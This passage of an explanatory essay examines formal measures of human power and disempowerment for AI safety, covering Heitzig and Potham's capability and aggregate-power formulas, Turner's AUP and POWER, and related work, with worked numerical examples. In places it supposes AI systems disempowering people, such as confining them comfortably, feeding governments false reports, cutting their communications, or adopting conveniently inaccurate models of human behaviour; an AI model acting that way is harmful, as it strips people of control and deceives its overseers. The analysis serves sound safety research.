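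The discount factor γ makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. The expectation depends on how the person behaves given the goal, what other people do, and the AI's policy.

For example, suppose a man at a railway station wants to get to the coast. He first has to find the right platform. The signs are confusing, and a man with his goal picks the right platform eight times in ten; otherwise he ends up on a train inland. At the platform there is a ticket barrier run by an AI, which opens nine times in ten. If it stays shut, he misses the last train. With γ at 0.95, the calculation runs backwards from the barrier:

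C(platform) = 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.855

C(station) = 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0) ≈ 0.65

The probability of success is 0.72, and discounting over two steps reduces it to 0.65. If the AI always opened the barrier, C at the station would rise to 0.72. If it instead made the signs so misleading that he found the right platform only four times in ten, C would fall to 0.32. A value based on the best possible policy would stay at 0.81 after the signs changed, because the best policy is to go to the right platform whatever the signs show.

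C is a probability reduced for delay, so it always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the AUs in the factory example. This means nobody can inflate a goal by choosing larger units when the measure combines different goals.

The axioms behind C are fairly weak. For example, C must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and must otherwise depend only on the probabilities of what could happen. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms narrow C down to a family of formulas, many of which treat risk differently. They use the simplest one, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. Another formula in the family could give the man at the station a different score from the same facts.

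### What the model has to predict

The figure of eight times in ten is made up, and a real measurement would need a source for it. The 2025 paper sketches a model in which people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose, with some randomness, according to how good they think each action is. In the second case, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × its estimated value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the man had no relevant habits and correctly valued the two platforms at 0.81 and 0, he would choose the right one eight times in ten with a β of about 1.7.

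However, people act on their own estimates of their chances, which may be wrong. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's own estimate therefore determines what they do, but only the AI's estimate of how likely they are to succeed by doing it counts towards their power. If the man wrongly believed that the coast train had stopped running, he might not look for the platform, and his power would then be low even with the barrier open.

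In this first version, the person's own estimate assumes that the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Unless the AI had committed itself to opening the barrier, the man would expect it to stay shut, so both platforms would look worthless to him and he would choose between them at random. Heitzig and Potham say they make this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not for realism. Travellers don't usually expect a ticket barrier to stay shut. The assumption may be sensible in an objective for an AI, but measuring how much power people really have requires the most accurate model available.

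The model is hard to make accurate because it must cover goals that nobody holds. A man's C for the goal of reaching the coast depends on what he would do if he wanted to go there, even if he is actually going to work. Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring his actual goal, which they consider changeable and impossible to identify from behaviour. But anyone fitting the model to data faces the same difficulty. A passenger who boards an inland train may have made a mistake or may have wanted to go inland, and the two cases have opposite implications for the estimate. There are also fewer examples of people pursuing more unusual goals. It is also unclear what to hold fixed when imagining a person with a different goal. A pacifist who wanted a war would presumably have different friends, habits and skills, and Carey and Everitt note that a person whose values changed might also pay less attention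 to the AI.

The formula also averages over every goal other people might have, and the 2025 version treats each goal in the set as equally likely. If one possible goal is to keep the platform blocked, the man's C falls even if no passenger wants that. Data on what people commonly want could correct this, but the measure would then depend on actual goals after all.

The AI also changes how people behave. Its best policy depends on what people will do, which depends on what they expect the AI to do. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct, but a game can have several equilibria, and the person's power might be different in each. The 2025 paper avoids this circularity by first calculating people's behaviour from their habits, their beliefs about one another and the AI's commitments, and then calculating the AI's policy. In the 2026 paper,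 people respond to what the AI has already done, which is part of the state of the world, but not to a policy they can't observe. For example, a man whom the barrier shut out last week may take the bus today.

Treating behaviour this way gives a unique answer if the world never returns to an earlier state, as the 2026 paper assumes. The first paper finds that in worlds with loops, even the calculation of human behaviour can have several solutions, unless people choose rather randomly. Some predictions also affect what they predict. If an AI expects people to stop using a service and therefore closes it, they will stop using it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI's model will sometimes have to make such predictions, and suggest having the model predict what would happen under hypothetical conditions as a possible remedy.

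They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which an AI comes to use a convenient but inaccurate model, especially of how people behave. In the station example, raising the assumed chance that the man finds the right platform from 0.8 to 0.95 increases C from 0.65 to 0.77. C would rise by less if the barrier always opened, yet changing the assumption leaves the man getting lost as often as before.

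## Choosing which goals to count

Goal-attainment capability covers one goal at a time, but a measure of power has to cover many. The result can depend as much on which goals we include as on what happens to the person. For example, the prisoner with seven lamps had no power over the places outside but a great deal over lamp patterns. The table compares five kinds of goal set that researchers and philosophers have proposed, some for other purposes.

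| Goal set | What its designers must know about human values | A loss it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward functions | Nothing | The death of one particular person |
| Survival alone | That people want to live | Lifelong confinement in comfort |
| Goals named by designers | Which areas of life matter | Anything nobody thought to name |
| Events that cover every possible state | Nothing in principle | One important goal among thousands of trivial ones |
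| A list of basic capabilities | Which abilities everyone needs | An ambition outside the list |

### Why random goals might work

Turner proposed using random goals in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that set out AUP. The idealized penalty in that post covers every goal that a computer program could express. No real agent could compute that, so he suggested that an advanced agent might manage with a few random goals. He expected AUs for different goals to rise and fall together because forms of power such as energy, money and time help with nearly every goal.

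Turner and colleagues later found some evidence for this. Five random goals were enough to avoid side effects in their small grids, and in larger simulated worlds Turner's group later needed only one, defined on a learned encoding of the agent's observations. If AUs for different goals were unrelated, designers would need to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble the wish to avoid a particular side effect.

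Small grids favour random goals, though. Each random goal gives a separate reward to every complete state of the grid, so they all depend on where the crate is. An agent that jams the crate into a corner can no longer reach any state with the crate elsewhere, including the best states for many of the goals.

In a large world, POWER measured with goals of this kind barely changes when many options are lost. The prisoner who could settle in any of ten rooms had a POWER of 10/11, and with N rooms it would be N/(N + 1). Losing half of the ten rooms lowers POWER from 0.91 to 0.83. Losing half of a million rooms lowers it by about one millionth, because the best remaining room is almost as good as the best of the million. People's goals, such as seeing a sister, don't usually have so many near-perfect substitutes.

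Turner argued that measuring effects on random goals would detect any "objectively" large impact. If an action is harmful in a way that doesn't depend on complicated human values, he reasoned, the harm must have a fairly simple explanation, which will apply to many other goals too. That is plausible for an asteroid strike. But by the same reasoning, a harm that does depend on complicated human values will affect few random goals. For example, the death of a language's last speaker doesn't change the world's supply of energy and materials.

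In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) show the problem on a small scale. They let an AUP agent and an ordinary agent each act for ten steps, then revealed a different goal and calculated how well each agent could pursue it from there. In one grid, the ordinary agent's route ran into a pacing human. The AUP agent did better on only 493 of 1,000 random goals, with a median advantage of −0.03. On the designers' intended goal of reaching the destination without hitting the human, its advantage was 495. A penalty based on twenty random goals had been enough to steer the agent around the human, yet the collision made almost no difference to a typical random goal. In a grid with a crate, the AUP agent did better on 780 of the 1,000 goals, and the researchers were unsure why the two grids differed. Still, random goals may be good enough for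 a penalty but much too crude for reporting what people have lost.

A theorem in the same paper indicates what the ideal goal set would be. If the designers will reveal the right goal at some later time, the agent does best by balancing the reward it expects in the meantime against its POWER, with each goal weighted by the probability the designers assign to its being the right one. For people, the equivalent would be to weight each goal by the chance that somebody will come to want it. Turner and colleagues admit that these probabilities are also hard to specify, so in practice any goal set is a substitute for them.

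### Goals that somebody has to choose

Turner began his 2020 redesign with the goal of survival, which is the extreme case of the common-currency idea. Survival makes some sense as a measure of power for an AI whose designers may want to switch it off, but people can live for a long time with hardly any power. If an AI confined everyone to a comfortable flat and raised the average lifespan from 80 to 100, a survival score would go up even though people had lost most of their other abilities.

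Designers can instead name some relevant goals. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the three learned sets of Q-values in the penalty for a more ambitious job. They expect the robot to become careful about anything that affects vases, floors or equipment. The designers would need to know which areas matter, but they wouldn't have to list the possible side effects or judge which are bad. However, they can overlook important goals. A hospital might name prompt appointments and accurate diagnoses, but not think of a patient's ability to get a second opinion from a doctor who doesn't use the AI.

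A goal set can avoid such gaps by covering every possible state of the world. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving an agent extra reward for how quickly it could reach a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely. The paper contrasts this with rewarding only the ability to return to the starting state. An agent making an omelette loses that ability as soon as it breaks an egg, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. If every state is a possible goal, the agent loses far more reward by starting the fire than by breaking the egg.

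Krakovna and her co-authors argue that simple goals of this kind are enough because complex ones can often be broken down into them. For example, if an agent leaves two vases intact, it can also do a task that needs both. But not all complex goals break down this way. A parent may be able to keep a job or look after a sick child but not both, and the conflict would not show up in a set that contains only the two separate goals. Goals that each specify a complete state do include such combinations, but weighting them equally gives most of the total to combinations nobody cares about. Krakovna and her co-authors leave learning better weights from human feedback to future work.

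Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states and require only that every state belongs to at least one goal. This condition is so weak that a single goal containing every state would satisfy it. Everybody would always have attained that goal, so no event could change anybody's power. They hope to derive a more useful set of goals from language models, which encode statistical information about what people in general want. This method doesn't require finding out what each individual wants, but it still relies on information about human values, and it probably favours the goals people write about most.

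A list of basic capabilities needs the most information. The capability approach in philosophy and economics, which Amartya Sen founded, judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum, who developed it further, drew up a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
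- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She argues that a just society owes everyone at least a threshold level of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Someone confined in a comfortable flat would fall below several of these thresholds. But the list probably wouldn't cover a mathematician's loss if AI systems proved every interesting theorem first, because the mathematician could still think, play and take part in politics.

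Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and preferred to leave the choice to public debate. Heitzig and Potham avoid lists because they are hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of what the entries mean. The AI can instead work out which actions lead to which states from the structure of its world model.

### From capabilities to individual power

Once we have a goal set, each person has a value of C for every goal in it. Heitzig and Potham combine these values into one number, individual power (I), which they derive from seven axioms:

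- I depends only on how many goals have each value of C, whichever goals they are.
- I changes smoothly with each C and rises when any C rises.
- If two situations have the same C for some goal, that shared value doesn't affect which situation has the higher I.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises I.
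- Multiplying every C by the same discount never changes which of two situations has the higher I.
- If a person's life has two parts that don't affect each other, and every goal combines an aim in one part with an aim in the other, the I of the whole is the sum of the I of the parts.

The first four axioms imply that I is an increasing function of a sum in which each goal contributes some amount f(C). The fifth makes f curve upwards, so raising C from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. The sixth leaves only powers of C, with an exponent ζ greater than 1. The last brings in a logarithm, because the chance of achieving two independent aims is the product of the separate chances, and logarithms turn products into sums. The result, in bits, is:

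I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all goals in the set. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

The exponent determines how much reliability matters. In the table, every possible outcome is a goal and delays are ignored. A person who chooses between two coin tosses picks which of two coins to toss, and the four possible outcomes are heads or tails on either coin.

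| Situation | Values of C | I, if ζ = 1 | I, if ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two sure outcomes | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of two coin tosses | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of four outcomes is certain, whatever the person does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes happens at random, whatever the person does | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With ζ = 2, each of the four coin-toss outcomes contributes ¼, so they add up to 1, whose logarithm is 0. Heitzig and Potham prefer this value partly because it makes the measure symmetric, giving a person 2 bits of power for full control over four outcomes and −2 bits when the outcome is left entirely to chance. However, it also gives someone with a known, unavoidable fate more power than someone whose fate depends on a lottery, although neither can influence what happens.

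Nussbaum would be unlikely to accept one consequence of the fifth axiom. Suppose a man can get his medicine with a probability of 0.8 and a court hearing with a probability of 0.2. If an AI changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.68 to 0.82, and his power increases by 0.27 bits. A threshold for each capability would draw attention to the court hearing, which he is now even less likely to get.

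Empowerment and I also differ in how they treat human error. Heitzig and Potham prove that I is at least as large as empowerment when ζ is 1, each outcome is a goal, and a perfectly rational person makes a single choice. This can fail if the person makes mistakes. Suppose someone picks from a menu using the exponential choice rule from the station example, with β = 3, and values the item they want at 1 and the others at 0. With 19 items on the menu, they get what they want 53% of the time and have about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 items, they succeed only 17% of the time, and their power falls to about 1.5 bits. Empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits because it doesn't account for mistakes.

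The two measures share another weakness. Krakovna and colleagues object that empowerment can stay the same when an agent makes one state unreachable and a different one reachable. The first axiom gives I the same property, so I doesn't change if an AI takes away a person's ability to see their family and adds an equally reliable ability to visit a new shopping centre. AUP's penalty increases with such a swap because gains don't cancel losses.

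### Wallpaper and constitutions

Suppose a woman can choose any of 1,024 colours for her living room walls. If each colour is a goal, she has 10 bits of power over her walls. She also has the deciding vote on a new constitution, which is worth 1 bit. By the last axiom, her power over both is 11 bits if each goal combines a colour with a result of the vote. If an AI takes over the decision on the constitution and doubles the number of colours, she still has 11 bits.

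If the goals are listed separately instead, the vote is worth even less. She can then attain any of 1,026 goals, and losing the vote leaves 1,025, a loss of 0.0014 bits.

A defender of counting could reply that a constitution matters because of what people can do under it, and that a good model would include those consequences. Including them helps to some extent. Suppose 500 further goals are attainable only under the new constitution and another 500 only under the old one, so that the vote gives her access to either group. If the two results are not counted as goals in themselves, she can attain 2,024 goals with the vote and 1,524 without it, so losing it reduces her power by 0.41 bits. But if the number of colours then doubled, she could attain 2,548 goals without the vote, and her power would be higher than before she lost it.

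The score also depends on how finely we divide the goals, even when the choices themselves stay the same. If we group the 1,024 colours into eight families, her power over the wallpaper drops from 10 bits to 3. If we describe the vote by its effects and count 100 separate goals that a yes would achieve and 100 that a no would achieve, its value rises from 1 bit to 7.6.

Splitting a goal into finer ones can raise or lower the score. A traveller who is certain of a seat on a train has 0 bits if "a seat" is the only goal. If we split that goal into a window seat and an aisle seat, and the traveller can choose between them, the score rises to 1 bit. If a machine assigns the seats at random instead, the two goals contribute ¼ each at ζ = 2, and the score falls to −1 bit.

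Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the score may be distorted or open to manipulation if some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals separately. How finely the model divides the world could then distort the score, because a model that distinguishes 1,024 colours has more states than one that distinguishes eight. Their warning about wishful thinking also applies to the choice of goals.

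Economists had a similar argument decades earlier. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for comparing menus by the freedom they offer. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that ranks menus by their number of options.

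For menus of two, the argument starts with any four options, a, b, c and d. The menus {a} and {c} are equal, so adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. The menus {b} and {d} are also equal, so adding c makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} offer the same freedom. When all outcomes are certain, log₂ k ranks menus the same way.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the third axiom. A menu with only a train and a menu with only a blue car offer equal choice. Under the axiom, they must remain equal when a red car is added to both, yet a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours. The wallpaper example has the same problem, since the 700th colour is barely distinguishable from its neighbours.

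Sen's reply went further. He found it odd to say that a person choosing among three options they consider terrible has as much freedom as one choosing among three they consider excellent. In his view, we can't judge freedom without asking what people value and have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham say that the capability approach inspired their measure, but their first axiom excludes this information. They mention that an AI could learn about people's actual goals and weight the sum accordingly. Goals about the constitution could then count for more than all the goals about wallpaper, if the AI had learned the right weights.

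### Goals that should perhaps not count

Some goals seem wrong to include at all, though whether including them matters in practice depends on how the measure uses them. Under strict non-obstruction, an AI fails if it makes even one goal in the set harder to achieve, which is why Turner's blue-paint helper passes only if the set excludes torture. The goal that no AI is ever activated causes more trouble, because switching on any AI makes it unattainable, even if the AI then does nothing. If the set included this goal, the test would forbid every AI.

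A single goal has very little influence in the formula for I. Someone who can attain 1,024 goals loses about 0.0014 bits if one becomes unattainable. This reduces the need to exclude goals, but it also gives important goals too little weight. Some people seriously want nobody to build advanced AI, and that goal would count for no more than wanting a particular wallpaper colour.

Harmful goals also affect the score in a second way, because one person's C depends on what other people might want, as with the blocked platform. Suppose Ben can attain all ten of his possible goals, and one of them is to keep Anna locked up. Anna's C for every goal outside her house is then 10% lower, even if Ben doesn't want to harm her. Removing the harmful goal from the set lowers Ben's power by 0.15 bits and raises Anna's, although nothing has happened to either of them.

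We could keep harmful goals in the set and rely on the victims' scores to show the harm. Nobody would then have to judge the goals, but the result would depend on how we weigh Ben's power against Anna's. This approach also wouldn't help with the goal that no AI is ever activated, since switching on a harmless AI has no victim.

The alternative is to exclude some goals by hand, which does require a value judgement. In 2018 Turner described AUP as "value-agnostic", meaning it can work without complicated information about human goals. Excluding torture conflicts with this only slightly, because nearly everybody agrees about torture and the judgement is far simpler than a full account of what people value. Other exclusions are more contentious. For example, a government could classify organizing a protest as a harmful goal, and a company could do the same with going on strike. If an AI then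 made protests and strikes impossible, the measure would show little or no loss of power.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a compromise for menus, counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This would remove torture and probably most of the near-identical colours, but keep the goal of preventing AI, since a reasonable person might well have it. Someone would still have to decide who counts as reasonable.

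Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. If every goal in a broad set is at least as attainable after a change as before it, the change is not a loss, whatever the weights. Most large changes will make some goals easier and others harder, so anyone who publishes a score should at least publish the goals behind it and show how the score changes under other reasonable sets. In the wallpaper example, a reader could then see that the woman's power stayed at 11 bits only because the score gave each new colour as much weight as a constitution.

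## From individuals to humanity

Once we have chosen a set of goals, we can give each person a score, but "humanity's attainable utility" is still undefined. Attainable utility belongs to an actor with a goal, and humanity consists of billions of actors who want different things and often get in each other's way, so we have to decide how to combine their scores. Simply adding them up goes wrong even in a game between two people with one coin each.

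### Why individual scores don't add up

In a project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. Each player receives a goal at random, and then all of them act at the same time. A strategy profile, written σ, specifies how each player would act for each goal they might have. The POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = average over i's goals of [the highest reward i could expect by changing only i's own action]

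The other players keep to their strategies in σ. In a team project, for example, a member's POWER is highest if the others do whatever that member wants, and lowest if they sabotage the work. The game has a single round, so the formula leaves out the two adjustments in the original definition.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so one player can gain only what others lose. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A player's best action is worth at least as much as what they actually do, so each player's POWER is at least their expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c. The two totals are equal only if every player already makes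 the best choice for every goal.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Carla and Dan each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Carla gets 1 and Dan gets −1. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed. The table shows three ways they might play.

| How both play | Carla's expected payoff | Dan's expected payoff | Total payoff | Carla's POWER | Dan's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
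| Always heads | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads three times in four | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heads half the time (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both always show heads, Carla wins every round, so her POWER is 1. Dan loses every round, but he could win every round by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1. Dan's mistake counts twice, once as Carla's chance to exploit it and once as Dan's chance to correct it, although only one of these can happen. The same is true of a chess game between two beginners, where either could win easily by playing well.

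Total POWER can therefore change greatly even when nothing has changed for the group. If an AI tutor taught Carla and Dan to play perfectly, their total POWER would drop from 2 to 0, while their total payoff would stay at 0. Anyone who measured humanity's power by adding up individual POWER would count the lessons as a severe loss for humanity.

The definition is also awkward for Turner's plan of watching the AI's own power, because a player's POWER depends on how the others play and not on the player's own skill. If Dan is an AI that has always shown heads and now learns to choose at random, his POWER stays the same, but Carla's drops from 1 to 0, which means she has lost all her power over the result.

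Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability, C, uses a prediction of what people would do instead of their best possible action, so it doesn't count opportunities they would miss. But it still considers one person's change of goal at a time. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of wanting the only vacant flat, and they draw lots if several want it. Someone who wants it will have about one rival on average and a probability of about 0.63 of getting it. The hundred capabilities add up to about 63, although only one person can have the flat. Each figure is correct for the case where that person wants the flat and the others have their usual mix of wishes. If all of them wanted it, each would have a chance of 0.01 and the total would be 1.

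The same POWER values have a different meaning when people share a goal. Suppose Carla and Dan both get 1 if their coins match and −1 if they don't. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, as in the competitive game, but now both can win. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 0. Better play therefore raises the total from 0 to 2, whereas in the competitive game it lowers the total from 2 to 0. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, the total equals the sum of the POWER each could have in the best case. The coin game suggests that this holds only if the players also coordinate.

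Human societies are somewhere between these extremes. Stavrianos expects that one player's gain in power will usually come at another's expense, and that power will become scarcer as players get better at taking their opportunities. This fits Turner's idea that agents fight over resources only once they are advanced enough. It also means that a rise or fall in total power can't be interpreted without knowing how much people's goals conflict.

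Even a team with a single shared goal can have a dangerous distribution of power. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could lower the other's expected reward by acting against it for one step. In one example, workers can each make a whole product alone or form an assembly line. The line produces more, but any one worker can stop it. In one of the paper's games, a player chooses between a safe action worth 2 and a risky action worth 3, which the other player could reduce to 0. If each unit of the other player's power incurs a penalty of λ, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the safe action is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

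This exposure doesn't show up in C if the model predicts that the powerful actor will behave well. When everyone relies on one company's AI for work, medicine and news, everyone may be able to achieve a great deal until the company withdraws it. Combining many such relationships is also difficult. Li and Dennis average over the other agents and leave the best method to future work. But if one of a hundred others can take 3 away from you and the rest can take nothing, the average is 0.03. It is also 0.03 if each of them can take 0.03, although that case contains no potential dictator. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they haven't studied people's ability to influence what other people can attain.

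### Alone, together and in practice

A sum of individual scores can also be too low, because groups can do things that none of their members can do alone. Game theorists describe this with an effectivity function. For every possible coalition, the function lists the sets of outcomes to which the coalition can limit the result, whatever everyone else does. A coalition has full control if it can force a single outcome, and no control if it can only ensure that some outcome will happen.

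The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the European Economic Community, whose founding treaty gave its six members 17 votes in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country alone could force or rule out any result, so by this standard none of the six had any power. Yet France, Germany and Italy together could decide any Commission proposal. Other proposals needed 12 votes from at least four countries, which took this ability away from the three without changing what any country could do alone.

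Luxembourg's vote made no difference to Commission proposals. All the other countries had an even number of votes, so no coalition of them could be exactly one vote short of 12. Its vote did matter under the four-country rule, because Luxembourg could be the fourth member that the big three needed. Having a vote is therefore a poor indicator of power, even within a group.

Heitzig and Potham's measure assigns individuals more power than an effectivity function does, because it relies on what other people will probably do rather than the worst they could do. It can still miss a loss of collective power almost entirely. Suppose an electorate of about a million chooses between two candidates, and each voter is equally likely to want either one, independently of the others. A voter's preferred candidate wins with probability about 0.5004, slightly more than half because her own vote might break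 a tie. If an AI abolishes the election and picks the winner by tossing a coin, that probability falls to exactly 0.5. With ζ = 2, each voter's individual power falls by only about 0.002 bits, but the voters as a group, who could previously have elected either candidate for certain, now have no influence.

This result depends on the assumption in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version that people's goals are independent. If each of the other voters had a 60% chance of agreeing with the woman, whichever candidate she wanted, her candidate would almost certainly win. Abolishing the election would then reduce her power over the result from 1 bit to −1 bit. A measure of humanity's power therefore needs a model of which goals people tend to share, as well as a list of each person's goals.

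The alternative is to measure groups directly. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest giving every group its own goals and capabilities and basing the aggregate on all the groups' scores. This would make the voters' loss obvious. The number of possible groups grows quickly, though. Six countries form 63 groups, counting single countries, and thirty people form more than a billion. Someone would have to select the groups that matter, such as nations, towns, trade unions and religions, and people who belonged to many of them would be counted many times.

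We would also have to decide how well to assume a group coordinates. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the six countries vote on how many millions to spend on border protection, and all of them prefer any sum to none. France, Belgium and Luxembourg vote for 5 million, Italy and the Netherlands for 10 million, and Germany for 1 million. The most popular sum, 5 million, gets only seven of the 12 votes it needs. If Italy alone switched to 5 million, that sum would have 11 votes, and no other country could break the deadlock alone either. The deadlock is therefore an equilibrium, even though everyone dislikes it. If Italy and the Netherlands switched together, 5 million would pass with 13 votes.

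No country can end the deadlock alone, and although all of them together could, they may not. If the measure counts what people could do with perfect coordination, humanity will appear to have enormous power almost regardless of what happens, because eight billion people acting together could stop using nearly any technology tomorrow. If it counts only what people will do, every existing failure to cooperate will count as a lack of power. This is more realistic, but it makes the score depend on difficult predictions about politics.

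The difference between these two quantities is worth measuring in its own right, because an AI could make it much harder for people to act together in practice without making it impossible. If an AI cut the telephone lines between the six governments, they would keep their voting rights and could still end the deadlock if they happened to switch together, but they would be much less likely to do so. Feeding each government false reports about the others' intentions might have the same effect, and so might making official messages too numerous to read.

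### Weighing one person against another

Even if people never interacted, we would still need to decide whether a large gain for one person makes up for a loss to another. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers I of everyone alive at a given time into a single number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all people, and ξ, which must be greater than 0, sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. At ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 10 bits adds about a thousandth. P falls as the sum rises, so people with little power have the most influence on P.

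Most of the axioms behind this formula carry over from individual power, with people in place of goals. For example, P depends only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. Discounting everyone's capabilities in the same way also never changes which of two situations has the higher P. The axiom about independent parts of life applies only to a population of one.

Three further axioms concern distribution. Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. Transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Finally, one person can lose so much power that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham need only one of the last two axioms for their proof, since either leads to the same formula.

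Discounting every capability by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and the discount axiom requires that this leave the ranking unchanged. Only three kinds of sum meet this requirement. The first adds up bits directly, the second is dominated by the most powerful people, and the third is dominated by the least powerful. The axioms about distribution rule out the first two. Heitzig and Potham defend the resulting strong aversion to inequality on the grounds that their main worry is disempowerment, and they compare it to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

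With two people and ξ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| First person's power | Second person's power | Total bits | Sum in the formula | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 + ¼ = 1.25 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 + 1/1,024 ≈ 1.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ | 1 |

The first two situations have the same total, but P is lower for the unequal one. P stays below 0 as long as the first person has 0 bits, however much the second gains. By this measure, two people with one bit each are therefore better off than one person with no choice and another who can attain a thousand goals.

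The trade-offs are milder for small losses. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, if a person with many options loses one, giving two to someone with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many, can make up for it. This is because, under the formula, the value of an extra option falls with the square of the number a person already has.

The protection of a person's last choice is also weaker than it looks, because at ξ = 1 it holds only against gains by one other person. If two others each rise from 1 bit to 3, the sum changes from 1.5 to 1.25, and P goes up even though the first person has lost everything. The general rule is a corollary in the 2026 paper. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while k others start at 1 bit, no gain to those others can make up for the loss as long as

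k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Before the change, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum, so the sum is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits adds 1 and the others add a positive amount, so the sum exceeds 1.

To protect one person against gains by everyone else, k would have to be about eight billion. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, ξ would have to be about 33. Heitzig and Potham don't propose such a value, and it has some strange consequences.

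The protection no longer concerns only the last choice. Shifting everyone's power by the same amount never changes the ranking. So when everyone starts at 10 bits, one person's fall to 9 is protected as strongly as a fall from 1 to 0 when everyone starts at 1. Suppose everyone in the world can attain 1,024 goals, and a new railway would take half of them from one homeowner. No benefit to the other eight billion people could justify building it. But if the homeowner lost only 475 goals, a gain of four for everyone else would justify it. Few theories of rights would draw such a sharp line at half of what a person can do.

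Such a large ξ would in effect give a veto to the person who would end up with the least power. It wouldn't forbid every change that hurts somebody. If doing nothing left another person worse off than the railway would leave the homeowner, building it could still raise P. Nor would such a ξ protect people who start with more than others. If one person has one bit more than everyone else, a gain of one bit for any single other person would offset the loss of that bit, as would a minute gain for all the others together.

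A high ξ also makes P a poor indicator of what has happened to humanity as a whole. The next table gives the change in P, calculated from the formula, for a population of eight billion people who start with 10 bits each unless otherwise stated. Since P for a single person is ξ times their individual power, figures are best compared within a column.

| Event | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
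| One person falls from 10 bits to 0 | −0.0000002 | −0.18 | −297 |
| Everyone falls from 10 bits to 2 | −8 | −24 | −264 |
| Everyone but one falls from 10 bits to 2, and that one has 0 bits throughout | −8 | −23.8 | about 0 |

At ξ = 1, P reasonably summarizes what happens to most people, but it would not change noticeably if one person lost everything. At ξ = 33, one person's ruin lowers P more than a fall from 10 bits to 2 for all of humanity. More troubling still, the last row shows that if one person has no power in any outcome, perhaps because of a permanent coma, nearly everyone else can lose nearly everything and P will hardly change.

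In this example, ξ = 3 seems a sensible compromise because P falls noticeably in all three cases. However, it protects a person's last bit against gains by at most seven others, and it works well only because people start with 10 bits. If a finer division of goals gave everyone except the person in the coma 20 bits, an eight-bit loss for each of them would lower P by only 0.16 instead of 23.8. So we need to settle how finely to divide the goals before we can choose a sensible ξ.

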